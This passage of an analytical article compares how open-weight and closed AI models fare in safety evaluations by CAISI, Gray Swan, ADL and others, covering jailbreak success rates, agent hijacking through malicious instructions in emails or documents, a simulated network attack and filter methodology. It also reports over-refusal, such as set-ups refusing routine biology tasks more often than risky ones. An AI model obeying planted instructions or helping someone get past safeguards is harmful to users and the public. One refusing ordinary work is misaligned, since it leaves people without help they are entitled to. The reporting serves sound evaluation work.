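| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 11 on average | 28.5 on average |

K3 finished the network attack in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, but the simulated network has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through.

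The closed models in that table ran with their filters off so that refusals wouldn't hide their ability, which means the test can't be used to compare how often K3 and the US models refuse. Moonshot also hadn't released K3's weights when the assessment came out, and the two institutes don't describe what filters, if any, were running on K3. The test does show that K3 complied with its requests, which matters more as models become more capable.

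Z.ai has since been more careful with GLM-5.3, which it trained specifically to find security flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its controls, and let only selected security partners use the model in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such a delay helps after release only if Z.ai uses it to change the weights, because access restrictions no longer apply once anyone can download the model.

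Resisting agent hijacking is largely separate from refusing harmful requests, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other, though reports often list both under "security". In a hijacking attack, the user is harmless, but an email or document that the agent reads contains a malicious instruction. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow such instructions. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks in CAISI's set, but it failed sooner than the US closed models when an automated system searched for new attacks.

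### Wider comparisons

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026, scores 54 models on chemical and biological misuse. Each score is the chance that a single attempt, of one or several turns, gets past a model's safeguards. Among the newest closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on chemical misuse and 2.9% on biological misuse, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

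Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models for prizes. In the round held November 16 to 27, 2026, attacks on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in 11.4% of attempts, the highest rate among 24 models. The lowest rate was 0.3%, for the closed model GPT-6.1 Terra. These are the two extremes, so they don't show how typical open-weight and closed models compare.

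The rates are also for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one in fifteen would succeed about 84% of the time against Nemotron and about 4% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra. iAfrica reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

Gray Swan developed 12 of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. There is little sign that the partnership helped Nvidia's scores. Nvidia's model came last in the November competition and was the most vulnerable to hidden instructions, failing 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks.

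Other comparisons find less difference between open and closed models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that the two groups have similar safety overall and that open-weight models score notably lower only on biological risks. The estimated cost of defeating the four closed models on FAR.AI's leaderboard also varies by more than a hundredfold. The average for either group depends heavily on which models the tester includes.

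In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that fights antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models, many of them small enough to run on a personal computer. It sent each model ten prompts, ten times each, for a total of 1,700 answers. The models gave harmful content in 68% of answers about untraceable guns and silencers, 44% of answers to a request for the addresses of synagogues and the nearest gun shops, and 14% of answers to a request for Holocaust denial. Most of the addresses the models gave were wrong.

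ADL combined three rates into a "guardrail score":

score = w₁ × refusal rate + w₂ × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − w₁ − w₂) × (1 − harmful rate)

The evasion rate counts answers with phrases that excuse the content as educational or hypothetical, so it comes close to measuring hedged compliance. The weights w₁ and w₂ vary by prompt, with more weight on refusal where ADL thought a model should always refuse. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 1 whatever the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 largely by refusing nearly every prompt, so ADL left it out of most of its results.

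Among the rest, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 0.84, and Google's Gemma 3 lowest, at 0.57. ADL also tested two closed models for comparison. GPT-4o scored 0.94, but the newer GPT-5 scored 0.75, below Phi-4. ADL suggests GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o because it tends to give partial, high-level answers where GPT-4o refused.

The scoring could make such answers look worse than they are. ADL detected harmful content partly by searching for words such as "weapon" and "bomb", which also appear in good explanations of why something is dangerous. Its researchers reviewed answers by hand to reduce these errors, but they acknowledge that some remain and call the work an exploratory case study. The score also isn't a direct refusal rate, because some prompts were plain and others came with a cover story. The individual failures are still worth knowing about, but the ranking is weak evidence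 for these reasons.

### Bare weights against filtered services

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers with no added filter. It tested the refusals of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through the companies' cloud services, with all the safeguards the public gets. Artificial Analysis does the same for its Safety Index. Ticong writes that CAISI also ran the models in the 2025 evaluation from local weights, but that can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 aren't public.

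CAISI's reason is that each model should run as it would for its users, and a self-hosted model comes without a filter. In iAfrica's report, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, similarly says that a company hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in".

Critics reply that the comparison credits closed models with protection that a filter provides. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes uncensored models, argues that CAISI's 2025 result reflects open models' having fewer layers of protection in general rather than a problem specific to DeepSeek. He also calls the evaluation a political "hit piece". The politics were visible in NIST's announcement, which quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to check the method, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. According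 to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, CAISI itself said that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

gpt-oss was one of the four US models, so Hartford is also wrong to complain that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. But NIST's summary doesn't break down the 8% by model, so it's unclear how gpt-oss did without a filter. In the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which used quite different variants, gpt-oss-120b and R1-0528 were only 17 points apart. Hartford's objection to private test prompts is stronger, because outsiders can't check them, though publishing them would let developers train on them.

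*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) provides the best evidence that filters matter. It gave biology tasks to AI agents and recorded whether each refusal came from the model or from its provider's filter. In most set-ups, filters accounted for more refusals than models did, but they didn't make the systems better at distinguishing risky tasks from routine ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks designed to be risky, and nearly every set-up refused the routine ones more often. A closed model's high refusal rate may therefore be a poor measure of its safety tuning, or even of how well the whole service recognizes danger.

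A filter can also reverse a ranking. In DeepSeek's own template test, R1 did far worse than OpenAI's o1 when R1 ran without the company's filter, and better than o1 when R1 ran with it. Both results are accurate, but the first measures R1 alone and the second measures R1 combined with the filter.

| Question | Fair comparison |
|---|---|
| What can someone get by prompting a downloaded model, compared with a closed service? | Bare open weights against the closed service with its filters on |
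| Which developer's safety tuning works better? | Both models with filters off |
| Which hosted service is safer? | Both services as the public meets them |
| What should a company expect if it adds its own filter to an open-weight model? | Open weights with that filter against the closed service |

CAISI's design answers the first question well. Headlines tend to apply its results to the second, where the design gives closed models an advantage of unknown size. CAISI could probably have measured that advantage, because its ability tests used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer safeguards switched off and the safety tuning still in place. Running the 30 cyber requests on those versions would have shown how much of the US models' lead came from the outer safeguards.

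Several of the findings don't depend on this dispute. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 all ran without filters, so comparisons among them are fair. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals on exploit tasks is informative even without a comparison to US models. CAISI also chose a realistic version of GLM-5.2 to test, the compressed weights that Z.ai appears to serve to users.

### Why prompt-only results are a lower bound

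CAISI describes its GLM-5.2 results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Anyone with the weights can try every prompt the testers tried, and can also retrain the model or download a copy with its refusals removed. A determined user can therefore get help with at least as many requests as the testers did with their best prompt, and probably many more. This makes the refusal rate the most protection the weights could offer against such a user.

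CAISI chose the most effective of 30 variants for each model, so its rate may overstate how often a model would comply with someone who asks once in their own words.

Prompt tests come closer to covering what an outsider can do with a closed model, since users can't change the weights. Someone may still find a better prompt, but the company can then patch the weakness for all users at once, while an open-weight developer can fix it only in the next release.

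The gap between the bound and the true value depends on how often the model originally refused. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, so removing its refusals could greatly change how it responds to them. It didn't refuse exploit development, so its scores of 21% to 24% on the full ExploitBench are probably close to what a stripped copy would achieve with the same tools. Opus 4.8 scored 38% with its filters off.
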